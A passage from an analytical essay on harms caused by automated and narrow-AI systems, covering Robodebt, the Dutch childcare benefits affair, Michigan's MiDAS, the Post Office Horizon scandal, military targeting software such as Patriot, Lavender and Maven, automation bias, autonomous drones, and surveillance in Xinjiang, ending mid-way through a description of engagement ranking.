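The royal commission knew of several people who had died by suicide after the department claimed debts from them. TRT World gives the number as at least three, and Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that mothers of people who had died gave evidence. This count is too small and uncertain to show how many deaths the scheme caused. But the commission found that the deaths had not led either department to review how it raised debts, in a passage reproduced in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*.

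### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

A machine-learning model caused only part of the harm in the Dutch childcare allowance affair. The tax authority paid parents the allowance in advance and checked later whether they had been entitled to it.

Parents had to pay part of the childcare bill themselves. The authority interpreted the law to mean that a parent who could not prove the full contribution was entitled to nothing. A parent who received €10,000 for a year, owed a contribution of €1,000 and could prove payment of only €900 would have to repay the whole €10,000, although only €100 was in doubt. The country's highest administrative court accepted this interpretation for years, until October 2019.

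Officials came under political pressure to be strict after a fraud scandal in 2013, and they made matters worse. They stopped payments to whole groups of parents because they suspected the parents' childminding agency. They also labelled many parents as grossly negligent or dishonest, which barred them from repaying in affordable instalments.

The learned model chose which applications to check. Developers trained it on past applications classified as correct or incorrect, and one of its inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Applications with the highest risk scores went to an official, who was not told why the score was high. In 2020 the Dutch data protection authority found this use of nationality unlawful and discriminatory. It also found that officials had used nationality when looking for organised fraud, so the discrimination was not confined to the model.

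A model can learn this kind of bias from uneven checking. If 5 per cent of parents in each of two groups of 10,000 make a mistake, and officials check 30 per cent of one group and 10 per cent of the other, they will find about 150 mistakes in the first and 50 in the second. A model trained on these records, with unchecked applications counted as correct, would rate the first group three times as risky as the second. Officials who followed its scores would then check the first group even more. Amnesty International warned of this feedback loop in *Xenophobic Machines*, its 2021 report on the affair, but it is hard to establish how far the loop affected the real scores.

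The model therefore influenced which parents were checked, while the law and the officials determined what happened to those who failed. Under a proportionate repayment rule, the same biased model would still have discriminated, but far fewer people would have gone bankrupt. Large repayment demands also predate the model. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* describes a family from whom the authority reclaimed tens of thousands of euros for 2006 to 2009.

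According to early counts, about 26,000 parents were affected. By March 2026, 69,000 people had applied for redress and the government had recognised more than 43,000 as victims, with an average payment of over €40,000, according to the Dutch government notice *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (Rijksoverheid, 2026). The budget is approaching €12 billion (NPO Radio 1, *Staatssecretaris toeslagenaffaire Palmen wil zichzelf overbodig maken*).

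The number of victims could still rise or fall. *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (Rijksoverheid, 2026) reports that about 7,400 parents were objecting to their assessments in February 2026. But the family described by Welingelichte Kringen received more than €690,000, and a court later found that the authority had not been biased against them. The newspaper NRC reported that thousands of others may have been compensated in error, because the government assumed for years that officials had stopped their payments without warning. The family's lawyer disputes the court's reasoning and expects an appeal.

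Redress is now also handled slowly and in bulk. Blik op Nieuws' *Rechtbank legt dwangsommen op aan Dienst Toeslagen voor te trage hersteloperatie* reports that in June 2026 the highest administrative court found that decisions on parents' actual losses had stalled completely. The government may also owe compensation to the parents' children. *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*, a set of parliamentary questions by Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti (2026), cites a November 2026 ruling that the state is liable for harm to an affected parent's children.

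The allowance system still generated 576,000 large repayment demands in 2024, according to Accountancy Vanmorgen's *Kabinet* (2026), although officials had suspended intensive checks in 2020 and did not resume them until 2025. The government blames the system's complexity, as allowances depend on income that can change during the year. People whose savings slightly exceed a limit can lose an entire allowance.

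### Fraud findings in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency issued fraud accusations automatically through the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), a fixed-rule system it began using in October 2013. Employers reported wages by quarter, and MiDAS could spread them evenly over the quarter's weeks. Someone who had worked in January and claimed benefits in March could therefore appear to have hidden wages. This was the same averaging error as in Robodebt.

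MiDAS then sent the person a questionnaire, often to an online account they no longer used. If the person did not answer within about ten days, the system recorded a finding of fraud, and no employee had to review it. State law allowed a penalty of four times the overpayment, so a supposed overpayment of $1,000 could become a demand for $5,000 before interest. The agency collected the money from wages and tax refunds.

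The agency later re-examined its own decisions. In the first 22,427 cases that MiDAS had decided without human review, it withdrew 93 per cent of the fraud findings. The full review, completed in 2017, gave these results:

| Fraud findings from 2013 to 2015 | Cases | Wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Made by software alone** | 40,195 | 85 per cent |
| **Made with some human involvement** | 22,589 | 44 per cent |

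These percentages come to about 44,000 wrong findings. A finding counts as wrong here if the agency withdrew the accusation of fraud, though some of these people may still have been overpaid by mistake. The agency did not assign cases to the two groups at random, so the difference in error rates does not measure exactly how much human review helped. But a 44 per cent error rate shows that involving a person somewhere in the process was a poor safeguard. In 2022 the state agreed to a $20 million settlement.

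Here, too, people made the most harmful choices. Legislators set the penalty, and officials decided to treat silence as evidence of dishonesty and to send out accusations without review. The software applied those choices to tens of thousands of people.

### The Post Office scandal

Britain's Post Office began using Fujitsu's Horizon accounting software in 1999. Subpostmasters, who ran local branches as independent businesses, entered their sales, and Horizon calculated how much cash each branch should have. When bugs made that figure too high, the branch appeared to be short of money. The Post Office demanded that subpostmasters make up the difference and prosecuted many of them for theft or false accounting.

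Horizon kept accounts by following fixed rules. This brings it close to the broad sense of narrow AI used here, although it involved no machine learning and made no decisions about people. Post Office staff chose whom to pursue, lawyers prosecuted, and juries or magistrates convicted. The scandal is therefore a useful comparison for automated decisions, though not for software as such.

The burden of proof was reversed here as well. The Post Office held subpostmasters responsible for shortfalls they could not explain, although they had little access to the data that might have helped. From 2000, English criminal courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. The Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical records that a defendant needed to challenge Horizon.

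In 2013 a barrister warned the Post Office that an expert witness from Fujitsu had failed to tell courts about bugs he knew of. The Post Office went on defending Horizon in public, and lawyers for convicted subpostmasters did not see the barrister's advice until 2020. By then, subpostmasters had won a 2019 High Court ruling that bugs in Horizon could cause shortfalls.

About 1,000 people were convicted in the Post Office scandal, according to the public inquiry's figures in The Independent's *The Post Office scandal in numbers*. The inquiry's chairman, Sir Wyn Williams, could not rule out "a real possibility" of a causal link between Horizon and 13 suicides. He did not find that the scandal caused them, but he added that other deaths may have gone unreported.

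The Justice Gap's *1,500 Post Office victims await compensation from ‘re-traumatising’ redress system* (2026) described the delays in redress. At the time, a 2024 law had quashed 611 convictions, and Fujitsu had paid nothing towards the cost. By the end of September 2026, more than 14,000 people had received a total of about £1.73 billion, according to the UK Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. The government has ordered an investigation into the software that branches used before Horizon.

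### Volume, proof and cover

Software played a different part in each case:

| | What the software did | What law and officials did |
|---|---|---|
| **Robodebt** | Averaged income and generated debts | Ignored the legal requirement to use actual fortnightly income |
| **Dutch affair** | Scored applications for checking | Reclaimed whole allowances and denied repayment plans |
| **MiDAS** | Spread wages over a quarter and recorded fraud | Treated silence as fraud and imposed fourfold penalties |
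| **Post Office** | Miscalculated branch accounts | Demanded payment and prosecuted |

Automation most clearly increased the number of wrong decisions in Australia, where it made it practical to apply a bad rule nationwide. The Dutch model increased the number less, because officials still had to examine the applications it selected. The number of people affected is also a poor guide to how badly each of them suffers. Robodebt billed far more people than were convicted in the Post Office scandal, but some of those convicted went to prison.

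Agencies could reverse the burden of proof without automation. Dutch officials demanded documents from parents before they had a risk model, and the Post Office could have done the same to its subpostmasters with paper ledgers. But automation made the reversal more tempting. An agency can investigate a few hundred people itself, but if it accuses 20,000 a week, it has a strong reason to make the accused do that work.

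Software also helped officials defend wrong decisions, most plainly at the Post Office, where prosecutors could present a computer's figures as proof. This effect is easier to exaggerate in Robodebt. The government had already included the expected savings in its 2015 budget, and ministers answered critics by citing the Ombudsman's report. Officials had secured that defence by misleading the Ombudsman, which they could also have done if the scheme had been run on paper.

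The route to harm was not new, and governments and a state-owned company already had the power to cause it. The harm was larger and faster in Australia. The safeguards are harder to judge, because officials deceived the Ombudsman and disregarded the tribunals. But even an honest tribunal system handles bulk decisions poorly because it corrects one case at a time and only for people who appeal, so a department can lose every appeal and still collect from everybody else.

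The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government publish the rules and algorithms behind automated decisions and consider giving a public body the power to audit them. Publication would have worked well against Robodebt, because any accountant could have spotted the flaw in dividing a year's pay by 26. It would be less effective for a learned model like the Dutch one, whose inputs may each look reasonable. An auditor would have to compare how often the model selected people from each group with how often people in that group had made a mistake, using a random sample of applications to avoid repeating the bias of past checks.

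## Software that selects targets in war

The harm from a mistaken air strike can't be undone the way a false debt can be refunded. Even so, armed forces have used software to help choose targets for decades, partly because their sensors collect more data than people can examine. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* cites an estimate from the satellite company Maxar that one analyst would need 85 years to review one day of the company's imagery.

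### From data to a strike

Militaries call the sequence that ends in a strike the kill chain. In simplified form it has five steps:

1. Radars, satellites, drones, intercepted messages and informants supply data.
2. Software or an analyst classifies what the data show, for example as a missile or a barracks.
3. Software or an analyst proposes the object as a target.
4. Planners choose a weapon and a unit to fire it.
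5. A commander approves the strike or, in an automatic mode, the weapon fires unless somebody stops it.

The US military's Maven Smart System, made by Palantir, helps with the first four steps. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* describes how Maven combines the data into one picture of the battlefield, finds the best-placed unit, and suggests a direction of attack and a munition.

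The person who gives approval at the fifth step usually sees the output of the earlier steps, not the raw data. They can therefore catch a mistake only if they have time to check and another source of information to compare the output with.

### Two friendly aircraft in 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado on 23 March 2003 and a US Navy F/A-18 on 2 April, killing three airmen. Fox News reported that a Patriot also tracked a third friendly fighter, which bombed the battery's radar in response.

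The Patriot's software follows fixed rules. According to MIT Technology Review, it classifies what the radar detects, mainly by how the object moves, and the crew see these classifications as icons on a screen. The battery also sends a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

The Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot system classified it as a radar-homing missile. British investigators found that the rules for recognising such missiles were too broad, and thought that the aircraft's equipment for answering identification queries had probably failed. The battery had no link to the wider network that might have identified the aircraft. Its crew had about a minute to decide, and they fired because they believed a missile was coming for them.

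The automatic mode mattered more in the second case. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that Patriot units had begun keeping their launchers on standby after the Tornado's loss. On 2 April a computer displayed a ballistic missile that did not exist. An officer ordered the launchers made ready, apparently as a precaution, but the system was in automatic mode and fired as soon as they were ready.

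According to SpaceNews, an investigation by the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, concluded that the Patriots had too much autonomy and were poor at telling friend from foe, and that the military could not combine their radar data with data from other sensors. According to an Army briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had trained for 12 years mainly against ballistic missiles and had lost some of their skill at tracking everything else in the sky.

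The Patriots' error rate was high per engagement but low per flight. The U.S. Army Research Laboratory puts friendly fire at 18 per cent of Patriot engagements, which is consistent with two friendly aircraft and the nine Iraqi missiles that Patriots apparently shot down. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign, so Patriots destroyed roughly one aircraft for every 20,000 flights. When nearly everything in the sky is friendly, even rare misclassifications account for a large share of engagements.

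The crews made honest mistakes, but their superiors had less excuse. Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq* reports that the board found the identification problem "not exactly a surprise" and was puzzled that nobody had properly fixed it. An army comes close to recklessness when it puts a weapon with a known fault of this kind into automatic mode.

### Lavender and the Gospel

A Patriot crew judges one object at a time, whereas the Israeli military reportedly used software to mark tens of thousands of people in advance as possible targets. The main source is *Lavender* (Abraham, 2024), an investigation for the Israeli magazines +972 and Local Call. Yuval Abraham interviewed six anonymous Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza.

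By their account, developers trained Lavender on data about known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It then scored most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Its inputs came from mass surveillance and included whether a person was in a chat group with a known militant and whether they often changed phone or address, as people fleeing a war also do. One officer said the training data included some employees of Gaza's civil defence, so the model could have learned to give high scores to people like them.

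The officers told Abraham that Lavender marked as many as 37,000 people in the first weeks of the war. They said that the army had checked a sample of several hundred by hand, found about 90 per cent of them correctly marked, and then approved the list for general use. If the sample was representative:

37,000 × 0.10 = 3,700 people wrongly marked

These 3,700 people would have had little or no connection to either group, and the figure excludes anyone who happened to be near them. It is an estimate of how many people were marked rather than killed, because no published source gives the number of them the army attacked.

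The 10 per cent error rate must refer to the people on the list, because a system that wrongly marked one in ten of all Gaza's residents would have marked more than 200,000 civilians, several times the number of people on the list.

In a passage that Longreads (2024) reproduces, one officer described himself and his colleagues as a "rubber stamp". He spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, since the armed groups have no women fighters. That check would rule out a woman using a militant's phone, but not a male civilian. At that rate, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour days, compared with more than 2,300 such days at half an hour per name.

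The Conversation describes two related systems. The Gospel (Habsora in Hebrew) proposes buildings to bomb, and "Where's Daddy?" alerts the military when a man marked as a target returns home, often to his family. Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to find about 50 targets a year in Gaza and that its new software had found 100 a day.

People set the limits on civilian deaths. Nordot reports that, according to Abraham's sources, the army would accept 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill a junior militant and as many as 100 to kill a commander. With a limit of zero, the same list would have led to far fewer deaths.

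The Israeli military rejected much of this account. It said it did not use an AI system to identify militants or predict whether somebody was one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people to attack, and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. It also denied having a policy of killing tens of thousands of people in their homes.

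No outside body has checked the system or its records, so the officers are the only source for the figures. They had direct experience, and several gave similar descriptions, but they can't show how every unit behaved. The army described its rules in its reply, and the officers described what they did under pressure, so both accounts could be partly true. If the officers are right about the sample, the army measured the error rate before it approved the list, and this would be a case of misuse under the definition used here. The harm would also pass California's threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries if strikes hit even 2 per cent of the wrongly marked people, although that threshold applies to a single incident.

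### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, US missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* puts the death toll at more than 150, including at least 123 children. Iranian state media counted 182 dead, according to KEYT.

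The school building was once inside a naval compound of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026) cites satellite analysis by Amnesty International showing that a wall separating the two went up between 2013 and 2016. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that a play area was visible on Google Earth as early as 2017 and that the school had its own website.

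The Pentagon had not published its inquiry by late October 2026, so information about it comes from officials who spoke anonymously, mainly to Bloomberg. According to these officials, whose account is summarised in The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, an analyst noticed the changes at the site in 2019 but entered them in a system that was not connected to the main targeting database, which continued to wrongly list the site as a military facility.

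Nobody caught the old entry before the strike. Some staff at US Central Command, which ran the campaign, expected Maven to flag out-of-date or inconsistent intelligence, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the data or for finding faults in it, and that there was no evidence its software had caused the mistake. The officials also blamed cuts to civilian-protection staff and an order for an overwhelming first assault, which left less time to check targets.

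Maven combined image-recognition models with Claude, a general-purpose language model made by Anthropic, so it was not purely narrow AI. Published accounts disagree about what Claude did. Military Times says that Claude ranked targets and drafted legal justifications for strikes. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, says that Claude scanned and summarised documents. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude did not directly create targets but helped to identify points of interest. EconoTimes, in *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026), cites Bloomberg for the claim that Maven recommended the school site. None of these accounts establishes that any software chose the school independently of the old record.

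Albergotti's sources, former officers and people familiar with the campaign, blame the people who had compiled the target list over many years. He adds that AI would have been unlikely to make this error, because comparing old and new satellite pictures, or searching the internet, would have revealed the school. He is probably right about where the false record came from. But the staff's reported reliance on Maven also matters, because they seem to have assumed it had run a check that nobody had asked it to run.

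The speed of the campaign is a weaker excuse for not rechecking targets than it seems. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 in the first month. Spending an hour rechecking each first-day target would have taken about 1,000 hours, or one working day for 125 people. The US military could have found those people, and it had prepared much of the target list long before the war.

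In October a UN-backed mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the strike was a war crime because it was indiscriminate. Whether it also counts as misuse here depends on what commanders knew about the state of the database, which the unpublished report may show. Palantir has built tools that look for signs that a target is no longer valid, and The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026) reports that Central Command now uses AI to check its intelligence. Such a check can help only if it uses information from outside the record in doubt.

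### Experiments on automation bias

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick measured automation bias in an experiment published in 1999. They asked 80 students to fly a simulated aircraft and watch a set of gauges. Half also had a computer aid that told them when a gauge needed attention. All the students knew that the gauges were always right and that the aid was very reliable but not perfect.

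| | With the aid | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Responded to events that the aid failed to mention** | 59 per cent | 97 per cent |
| **Followed the aid when it was wrong and the gauges contradicted it** | 65 per cent | does not apply |

The first row resembles what happened at Central Command, where staff reportedly took the lack of a warning from Maven as a sign that the intelligence was sound. The second is closer to an officer approving a name because Lavender has marked it. In both rows, people with access to correct information did worse because they also had a machine's output.

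Students in a laboratory have little at stake, and trained officers might do better. In a 2024 study, Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn gave 9,000 adults in nine countries a military task, identifying aircraft. Participants gave an answer, then saw advice from either a human analyst or an AI system and could change their answer. People with the least experience of AI tended to distrust it, and those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, but this overreliance levelled off among people who knew more. Training may therefore reduce the bias, but a short course could make it worse.

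Relying on a machine does the most harm when it is less accurate than a person. Military Times cites Pentagon data, reported in 2024, showing that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts.

### Similar mistakes without such software

On 3 July 1988 the American cruiser USS *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis combat system had correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing and sending a civilian code. The crew, who were fighting Iranian gunboats, told their captain that it was a military aircraft descending towards them. The Navy's investigators concluded that stress and the expectation of an attack had led the crew to distort what they read.

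In this case people overrode good data, which is the opposite of automation bias. A fully automatic Aegis might not have fired on the airliner, although the same setting might have wrongly shot down another aircraft. The equipment was also partly at fault, because the main displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Operators had to compare successive altitude readings while under fire.

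The nearest precedent for Minab is the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in May 1999, which killed three people. The CIA had meant to propose a Yugoslav arms agency as the target but misjudged its address from maps. American databases still listed the embassy at the site it had left about three years earlier, so the checks meant to protect it failed to catch the error. An intelligence officer who doubted the target telephoned colleagues, but the strike went ahead. These failures led to the bombing without any software that proposed targets.

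In October 2015 an American gunship attacked a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing at least 42 people. The charity had given the military the hospital's coordinates. The crew had taken off in a hurry, without a full briefing, and the gunship's data link had failed. When the targeting system pointed to an empty field, the crew looked for a building that matched a spoken description and chose the hospital. The gunship fired for about half an hour, while the charity's staff telephoned American officials to try to stop the attack. The military disciplined 16 people and attributed the attack to human error and equipment failures.

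In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, the law professor Rebecca Crootof (2026) compares Kunduz with Minab and a 2021 drone strike in Kabul that killed 10 civilians. She treats all three as preventable failures by the same institution. Her comparison is persuasive about how the harm happened, which was much the same with and without Maven, but less informative about volume. The planners of the Kunduz attack made one bad decision that night, while a system that proposes hundreds of targets a day can repeat one kind of bad decision many times before anyone counts the dead, as Lavender did if Abraham's sources are right.

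### Two people who looked again

In the early hours of 26 September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched a missile, and then four more. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had minutes to advise his superiors and told them it was a false alarm. He doubted the warning because he expected a real attack to involve far more than five missiles, the satellite system was new, and ground radar showed nothing. Investigators later blamed sunlight reflected from high clouds.

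Petrov's check worked because he compared the computer's report with the radar and with his own knowledge of how a war would probably begin. He could not launch anything, and officers above him might also have doubted the warning, although they would have had even less time. The claim, often made, that he alone prevented a nuclear war is therefore too strong.

A smaller case from spring 2026 involved the same kind of check. Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship*, relaying a CNN report based on four anonymous sources, describes an American intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for nuclear weapons. Armed personnel were preparing to board, and aircraft were already in the air, when officials examined where the claim came from. An analyst had entered details of the cargo into a chatbot, which misidentified the material, and had then used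 AI again to format the result as an official report. This was a general-purpose model, so the case is not evidence about narrow AI, but it does show how a standard format can hide a guess from the people who have to act on it.

### Cheap weapons that choose their own targets

Every system above belonged to a state. Some researchers fear that autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without further human instruction, would let small groups kill on a scale that now requires an army. The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued this most prominently, including in the 2017 film *Slaughterbots*, which shows swarms of tiny drones that recognise and kill particular people.

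His argument is about how many people an attack requires. It takes a thousand people to fire a thousand rifles, and nearly as many pilots to fly a thousand piloted drones. If each drone finds its own victim, a few people can release them all, and the number of deaths depends mainly on how many drones they can buy. The attackers could also select victims by age, sex or apparent ethnicity, which they can't do with a nuclear bomb.

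In a reply published the same year, Scharre argued that terrorists would struggle to obtain such weapons in large numbers and that defenders would adapt, using measures such as jamming and netting. Russell and several colleagues answered that people on an ordinary street would have no nets to protect them, and that if states mass-produced these weapons, some would reach the black market. The two sides disagree mainly about whether states will make millions of small anti-personnel drones and whether defences would reach civilians in time.

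Suppose each drone costs $500 and can kill one person:

| Deaths | Cost if every drone succeeds | Cost if one in five succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| **50 (about California's threshold)** | $25,000 | $125,000 |
| **10 million (global catastrophe)** | $5 billion | $25 billion |

A small group could raise the sums in the first row. The second row would require a state-scale programme, with up to 50 million drones and the explosives, storage and people to prepare them. Ukraine's government says the country built about two million small drones in 2024, with the support of a national industry and foreign money.

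The war in Ukraine also offers some evidence on how well such weapons work. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs a Ukrainian drone company, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets because they are camouflaged. Civilians in a city square are not camouflaged, so his figure is weaker evidence that such weapons would miss them.

In June 2025 Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia in lorries and used them to attack bombers at several air bases. Cheap drones launched from hiding did damage that once required an air force. But the attack took about 18 months to prepare and relied largely on human pilots, and few criminal or terrorist groups have the service's skills.

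Small groups can already kill dozens of people without autonomous weapons. One man with a lorry murdered 86 people in Nice in 2016. Drones that choose their own victims could raise that number into the hundreds or low thousands and let the attackers stay far away, so it is reasonable to fear an attack on the scale of California's threshold. A catastrophe on the scale of Bostrom and Cirkovic's threshold would depend on a state first building the weapons in enormous numbers and then using them or losing control of them.

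## Surveillance and content ranking in the persecution of minorities

A government that wants to persecute a minority has to find its members, and it meets less resistance if their neighbours already hate them. Narrow AI has contributed to both. In Xinjiang, in north-west China, police used a data platform to choose people to send to detention camps. In Myanmar, Facebook's ranking software influenced which posts people saw in the years before 2017, when the army drove most of the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, out of the country.

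### How police in Xinjiang chose people to detain

China began mass detentions of Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims in Xinjiang in late 2016. Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) cites credible estimates that "political education" camps held up to a million people, out of a Turkic Muslim population of 13 million. Police found many of them through the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), which collects data about residents and sends names to officials.

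Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the mobile app that officials use with the platform, and a Berlin security company, Cure53, took its code apart. They could not log in or see the central system, so their evidence is stronger on what officials had to ask and report than on how the platform made its calculations. In outline, it worked like this:

1. Cameras, checkpoints and devices that detect nearby phones recorded where people went. The platform also received data on electricity use, petrol stations and parcel deliveries.
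2. Officials added personal details during home visits and street stops, including height, blood type, car colour, religious status and contacts abroad.
3. The platform linked these data to each person's identity number and looked for anything that the police considered abnormal.
4. It sent an officer a "mission" to investigate the person.
5. The officer questioned the person or their relatives, sometimes searched their phone, and reported whether they seemed suspicious.
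6. Officials then decided whom to detain.

The app listed 36 types of people for special attention, including people who had gone on pilgrimage to Mecca without state permission, people who rarely used their front door, and people who had stopped using a smartphone. It also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and many programs that hide a user's browsing. One woman told Human Rights Watch that police found WhatsApp on her husband's phone. He said the phone had come with it installed, and she sent the phone's receipt as proof, but the authorities took him to a camp shortly afterwards.

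Most of the listed behaviour had nothing to do with religion or ethnicity. A rule about electricity use formally applies to everyone, so much of the discrimination probably came from how officials enforced the rules. The UN human rights office (OHCHR, 2022) cites reports that guards systematically checked members of ethnic minorities at roadblocks while other travellers passed through "green channels".

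It is uncertain how much the platform learned from data. Human Rights Watch found that much of it seemed to consist of simple conditional rules, such as an instruction to investigate anyone who drives a car registered to somebody else. James Mulvenon, an intelligence specialist at an American defence contractor, described it to the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists as a machine-learning system, but he had studied leaked documents about it, not its code. The app used face recognition, which relies on a learned model, to compare faces with identity photographs. On the published evidence, the platform was mainly fixed-rule software with some learned parts.

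### One week in June 2017

In November 2019 ICIJ published the China Cables, a set of leaked Chinese government documents. One bulletin reports that the platform produced 24,412 names of "suspicious persons" in about a week in June 2017. ICIJ and The Irish Times' *China Cables* between them give most of what happened next:

| Outcome | People | Share of names |
|---|---|---|
| **Sent to camps** | 15,683 | 64 per cent |
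| **Temporarily out of reach** | 5,508 | 23 per cent |
| **Put under preventive surveillance** | 2,096 | 9 per cent |
| **Arrested on criminal grounds** | 706 | 3 per cent |
| **Not accounted for in the published figures** | 419 | 2 per cent |

Officials detained at least 87 per cent of the people named, excluding the 5,508 they could not reach. Human review therefore removed few names, although the figures cover one week in southern Xinjiang and may not be typical. At that pace, detaining a million people would take about 64 weeks.

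The officials' instructions help explain the low rate of release. Under the leaked instructions, they had to detain people unless they could rule out suspicion. This reversed the burden of proof, as Robodebt did, but the consequence was detention in a locked dormitory rather than a bill. A camp manual from the same leak sets a minimum stay of one year and requires staff to double-lock the doors.

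Even a government that only wanted to catch terrorists would have had trouble with this method. China says that it arrested 12,995 terrorists in Xinjiang between 2014 and early 2019. Suppose every one of them was a real terrorist, and that a system could flag 90 per cent of them while wrongly flagging only 5 per cent of the region's other residents:

0.90 × 12,995 ≈ 11,700 terrorists flagged

0.05 × 25.8 million ≈ 1.3 million other people flagged

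About 99 of every 100 people flagged would be innocent. Police who cared about avoiding wrongful detentions would treat the list as a weak lead and investigate carefully, but police in Xinjiang detained most of the people on it. Human Rights Watch's *China Big Data Program Targets Xinjiang's Muslims* (2020) describes another leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu prefecture, apparently all flagged by the platform. The organisation's analysis, republished by IFEX, strongly suggests that the vast majority of people flagged were detained for lawful, non-violent behaviour.

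This is plainly misuse, because Chinese officials wanted, and got, a system that would help them detain large numbers of people on slight grounds. Boeing, by contrast, did not intend MCAS to crash aircraft, and the Australian government did not intend to bill people who owed nothing.

### The UN assessment and China's reply

In August 2022 the UN human rights office (OHCHR) concluded that China had committed serious human rights violations in Xinjiang. It said the arbitrary and discriminatory detentions might amount to crimes against humanity, a category of international crime covering widespread or systematic attacks on civilians. The office had interviewed 40 people with direct knowledge of the region, 26 of whom had been detained or had worked in facilities there. It judged several leaked documents highly likely to be authentic, but did not base any finding on them alone.

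A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman called the assessment "illegal, null and void" and a political tool of the United States and its allies, in a statement reproduced in the USC US-China Institute's *China's response to UN report on human rights in Xinjiang* (2022). China's mission in Geneva said that the UN human rights office had relied on lies fabricated by hostile groups, according to CGTN (2022), a Chinese state broadcaster. The Chinese embassy in London had earlier dismissed the China Cables as "pure fabrication" and told the Guardian, an ICIJ partner, that there had been no terrorist incident in Xinjiang for three years.

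The security argument has some weight, because attackers killed civilians in Xinjiang and other parts of China before 2017. Detaining a large part of a population may also prevent some attacks, but that does not show that the people detained were planning any. OHCHR asked the Chinese government for specific data in March 2021 and received no formal response. The interviews, the leaked documents and the app's code all support the same conclusion, and China's general denials do little to explain why they agree.

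The government says it closed the camps in 2019. OHCHR found signs that the government had moved towards long prison sentences instead. In an August 2024 statement quoted in WorldECR's *UN OHCHR on China* (2024), OHCHR said that many problematic laws and policies remained in place. VOA reported that when the UN's human rights chief called that month for an investigation of alleged abuses, a Chinese spokesman replied that the people of Xinjiang lived a happy life.

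### The Dutch population registers

The German occupiers of the Netherlands used paper records to find Jews. Municipalities already kept a card for each resident that recorded their religion. In January 1941 the occupiers ordered Jews to register, and about 160,000 people did, including some 20,000 whom the Germans classed as partly Jewish. A Dutch civil servant, Jacob Lentz, designed an identity card that was very difficult to forge. Officials in Amsterdam drew a map with one dot for every ten Jewish residents.

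The Germans deported about 107,000 Jews from the Netherlands and killed about 102,000 of them. In *The Dark Side of Numbers* (2001), William Seltzer and Margo Anderson compare the Dutch death rate of 73 per cent with 40 per cent in Belgium and 25 per cent in France, and argue that the Dutch registration system contributed to the difference. Registration cannot be the whole explanation, because the SS also had more control over the occupation in the Netherlands, and Jews there had fewer hiding places and escape routes. Marnix Croes found in 2006 that survival varied widely between Dutch municipalities, even though they all kept similar registers. He put more weight on how fiercely the local security police hunted people in hiding.

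The comparison shows that a state can find almost an entire minority without computers. Chinese identity cards state the holder's ethnicity, so police did not need the platform to learn who was Uyghur either. The platform was meant to select people within a population too large to detain as a whole, and to keep selecting as their behaviour changed. A card index could not easily do that, because it recorded who people were and where they lived, and a clerk had to update it by hand.

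Paper records were also easier to destroy than a database with copies in several buildings, which would survive a fire in one of them. In March 1943 members of the Dutch resistance set fire to Amsterdam's registry and destroyed an estimated 15 per cent of its records. The deportation trains had been running for eight months by then, so the attack came too late for many people.

### How engagement ranking works

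Finding people requires a state, or something like one, but anyone can spread incitement. A social media feed has room for only a few of the posts that a user could see, so a company has to choose an order. Facebook uses learned models to put the posts that a user is likely to react to near the top, a method known as engagement ranking. A simplified version has five steps:

1. The software collects recent posts from the user's friends, groups and pages, and may add posts from elsewhere.
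2. A model trained on past behaviour estimates how likely this user is to like, comment on or share each post.
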